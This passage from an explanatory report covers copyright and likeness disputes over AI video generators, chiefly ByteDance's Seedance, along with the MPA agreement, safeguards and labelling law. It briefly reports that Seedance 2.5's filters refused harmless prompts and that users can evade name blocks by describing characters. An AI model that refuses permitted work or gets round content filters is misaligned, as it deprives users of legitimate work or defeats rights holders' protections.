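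The closest case to Seedance is the suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. over MiniMax's video app, Hailuo. The studios sued two companies behind the app, one in China and one in Singapore. In May, a US court refused to dismiss the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the decision.

MiniMax first argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it. The court disagreed, at least for now, because the defendants had applied to register the name MiniMax as a US trademark. That is a weak connection to the United States, and ByteDance has much stronger ones. The defendant in the YouTubers' case is an American company, ByteDance Inc., and CapCut sells Seedance to Americans.

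The court then accepted that copyright protects distinctive characters separately from the films they appear in. The studios' lawyers had generated sample videos with Hailuo, and the court found that these made it plausible that the app "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The studios also pointed out that the videos often included costumes, props and backgrounds that the prompt hadn't asked for. If a prompt names only a superhero and the video shows the right belt buckle, the model probably learned the buckle from the studio's pictures, so the video is also evidence of what the model was trained on.

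MiniMax had also advertised Hailuo with the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. That was enough for the court to let the studios argue that MiniMax had encouraged its customers to infringe. MiniMax had also kept offering the service after the studios complained. ByteDance began adding safeguards within days of the first complaints, which would probably help it in a similar case, but only against a claim that it encouraged infringement. A company that makes an unauthorised copy itself is liable whether or not it meant to infringe.

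Developers also have some good arguments on output. Many generated clips are not copies of anything, and a user may want a character for a parody or may change the clip beyond recognition. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, compares the output to an unfinished painting and says nobody infringes before the painting is done. The studios may have to argue over each clip separately, which would be slow and expensive.

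Midjourney also relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling, in a case about the internet provider Cox, that narrowed a company's liability for its customers' infringement. Midjourney argues that the studios must show "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement and haven't done so, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answer that Midjourney is misreading a decision about internet providers, and that the court left room for claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that the studios also say Midjourney's motion ignores their separate claim for vicarious liability, which generally applies to someone who profits from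 an infringement and could have stopped it.

The judge had not ruled by mid-October. A win for Midjourney would remove the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, but not the claims that it infringed directly. The outcome matters to ByteDance because its phrase "by users" is essentially the same defence.

#### How often a generator infringes

Most evidence about video models leaves out how many attempts failed, and a smaller ruling in the Midjourney case concerns the same gap. Midjourney wanted the studios to hand over the prompts they had tried that didn't produce the pictures in their complaint. If the studios needed hundreds of attempts to get one good picture of Yoda, ordinary customers would rarely get one by accident. The court refused in June to order the disclosure, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), whose author thinks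 the dispute also bears on fair use.

The MPA's examples from Seedance have the same limitation. They came from social media, where people share the most striking clips, so they show that 2.0 could produce protected characters but not how often it did. That may be enough for an infringement claim, since each clip counts, but it isn't enough to judge a filter. A filter that stops 99% of such requests would still let through 1,000 out of 100,000, more than enough to supply the examples in a letter.

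### The August agreement

On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and for Seedream, ByteDance's image model. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) reports that the two sides had started talking soon after the February letter. MPA chairman Charles Rivkin, who had accused ByteDance in February of disregarding the law, praised months of "constructive engagement".

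The MPA and ByteDance haven't published the terms of their agreement. Their joint announcement mentions only protection, and neither side's statement refers to a licence or payment. However, TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* describes the agreement as a framework for how the models can draw on existing films and series, which sounds like a licence.

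A memorandum of understanding is often not a binding contract, and it is impossible to know whether this one is without the text. The announcement doesn't indicate that the studios gave up the right to sue over past training. SAG-AFTRA isn't a party to the memorandum, and both sides' statements are about intellectual property, not actors' faces. Rights holders outside the MPA keep whatever claims they have.

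The announcement names TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina "among others" as services that offer the models. It doesn't mention BytePlus or the companies that resell Seedance through the API, though "among others" may include them. This would matter to a studio worried about infringing clips, since customers outside China made up about half of 2.0's API use by the end of June.

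The MPA and ByteDance say they will keep working together after the agreement as the technology evolves, so releasing Seedance 3.0 without comparable protections would contradict what ByteDance said publicly in August.

### What the safeguards do

ByteDance applies CapCut's picture filter and the identity check for portraits before generating a video. Its invisible watermark doesn't prevent an infringing video, but it may help trace one afterwards.

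TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that ByteDance added more safeguards to Seedance in August. According to TheWrap, version 2.5 already had the advanced protections when it was released in July. Nobody outside the company seems to have published how often the safeguards work.

Filters of this kind have known weaknesses. Users may get around a block on a character's name by describing the character instead, and checking uploaded pictures does not stop the model from generating a character it already knows from training. Checking the finished video catches more, but it takes computing power and requires a reliable way to tell a protected character from a similar one. Voices are even harder to filter, because an ordinary person may happen to sound like a film star.

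The little outside evidence suggests that ByteDance's safeguards both miss infringing material and block harmless prompts. On 20 February, after ByteDance had promised improvements, the MPA's reviewers were still finding infringing clips on social media, though they had an interest in finding them and some clips may have been made before the promise. In August, 钛媒体's reviewers found that Seedance 2.5 rejected harmless prompts for a railway farewell and a sword fight. Neither was a proper test, which would send a fixed set of forbidden and permitted requests to CapCut, Dreamina and several resellers, and count both the forbidden requests accepted and the permitted ones refused.

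In June, ByteDance also previewed a licensing platform. Unlike filters, licensing could earn the studios money from fans who want to use their characters. It would also let ByteDance tell which uses of a character such as Darth Vader are permitted. But permission to generate a character doesn't automatically cover films the company may have copied for training before the licence existed.

### How the dispute delayed version 2.0 abroad

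In mid-February, Seedance 2.0 was available only as a limited test in China. ByteDance had planned to launch it worldwide in March, but The Information reported mid-month that the company had paused the launch after the disputes with the studios. CapCut then introduced the model in stages.

| 2026 | Where | Access to Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | China | Limited test |
| Mid-March | Rest of the world | Planned launch on hold |
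| Late March | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam | CapCut, for paying users |
| Later in spring | Japan, the United States, parts of Europe, Africa and the Middle East | CapCut, for paying users |

The first countries abroad therefore waited about six weeks after the official announcement. ByteDance started in countries where Hollywood studios are less likely to sue and left the United States, home to the studios and the two senators, for later. This order suggests that legal and political risk influenced the rollout, though prices or the number of CapCut users in each country could also explain part of it.

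Version 2.5 had no such delay, at least officially. Dreamina announced it for users outside China on the day of the Chinese launch. By then, ByteDance had been talking to the MPA for months. A long delay for Seedance 3.0 is therefore less likely than it would have been in the spring. A new version could still cause trouble if it does something the existing safeguards weren't designed for, or if a clip goes viral in the first week, as happened in February.

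### Labels on generated video

A late December release would be subject to labelling rules in the three largest markets, although in the United States individual states set those rules.

| Where | Rule | Applies since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Measures for labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Visible notice on the video and a hidden label in the file |
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable mark; disclosure of deepfakes |
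| California | AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Hidden mark, optional visible label, free detection tool |
| New York | Law on synthetic performers in advertising | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers disclose AI-generated performers |

China has the most detailed labelling rules. A generated video must carry a visible notice at the start and near the player, and its metadata must identify the service that made it. Platforms such as Douyin must check for this metadata and warn viewers when they find it. A customer, such as a film-maker, can ask for a clip without the visible notice but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

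In the European Union, ByteDance would have to mark every clip in a way that software can detect, and anyone who uses the model to make a deepfake would have to disclose that it is AI-generated. For a clearly artistic or fictional work, a notice that doesn't interfere with viewing is enough. EU legislators agreed to give generators already on the market before August extra time to comply, but a model first released in December would be unlikely to qualify. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

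The AI Act could also settle some of the questions about training. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's guidelines count large text-to-video models as general-purpose. If ByteDance offers 3.0 in the EU, it should have to disclose more about its sources than it did in the paper on 2.0. But the summary doesn't have to list individual works, so it might not show a studio whether its films were used.

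The United States has no general federal rule on labelling generated video. California's law applies to developers whose generators have more than a million monthly users, a threshold ByteDance could easily reach through CapCut. These developers must put a hidden mark in generated video and require companies that license the model, including resellers, to keep it. New York's law fines advertisers $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

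### Using someone's face or voice

Labelling a video as AI-generated doesn't make it legal to use someone's likeness, so a clip of Tom Cruise can be unlawful even if it is properly watermarked.

China's Civil Code has protected people's portraits since 2021 and specifically forbids faking them with information technology. It gives voices similar protection. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services that let users edit faces or voices to remind them to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

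These rules work well when a producer copies one actor, but they are harder to apply to AI short dramas whose characters, according to reports in autumn 2026, blended real actors' faces. The Civil Code protects an image by which people can recognise a particular person, so an actor whom viewers can still recognise in the blend has a good claim. If the face is an even mix of two stars and viewers disagree about whom it resembles, both actors may have contributed something valuable, but neither may be able to prove it. A filter that compares faces with a list of celebrities has the same difficulty, because each match gets weaker as more faces are blended.

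The European Union has no single law on likeness. A recognisable face counts as personal data, so the EU's data protection law usually applies. Member states also have their own rules on portraits, so an actor may have different rights over the same clip in Germany and in Spain.

American protection also varies by state. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers voices as well as faces and can apply to companies that offer a tool made mainly for producing unauthorised likenesses. A general video model like Seedance probably isn't such a tool. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It would not cover the rooftop fight, so Cruise and Pitt would have to rely mainly on state law.
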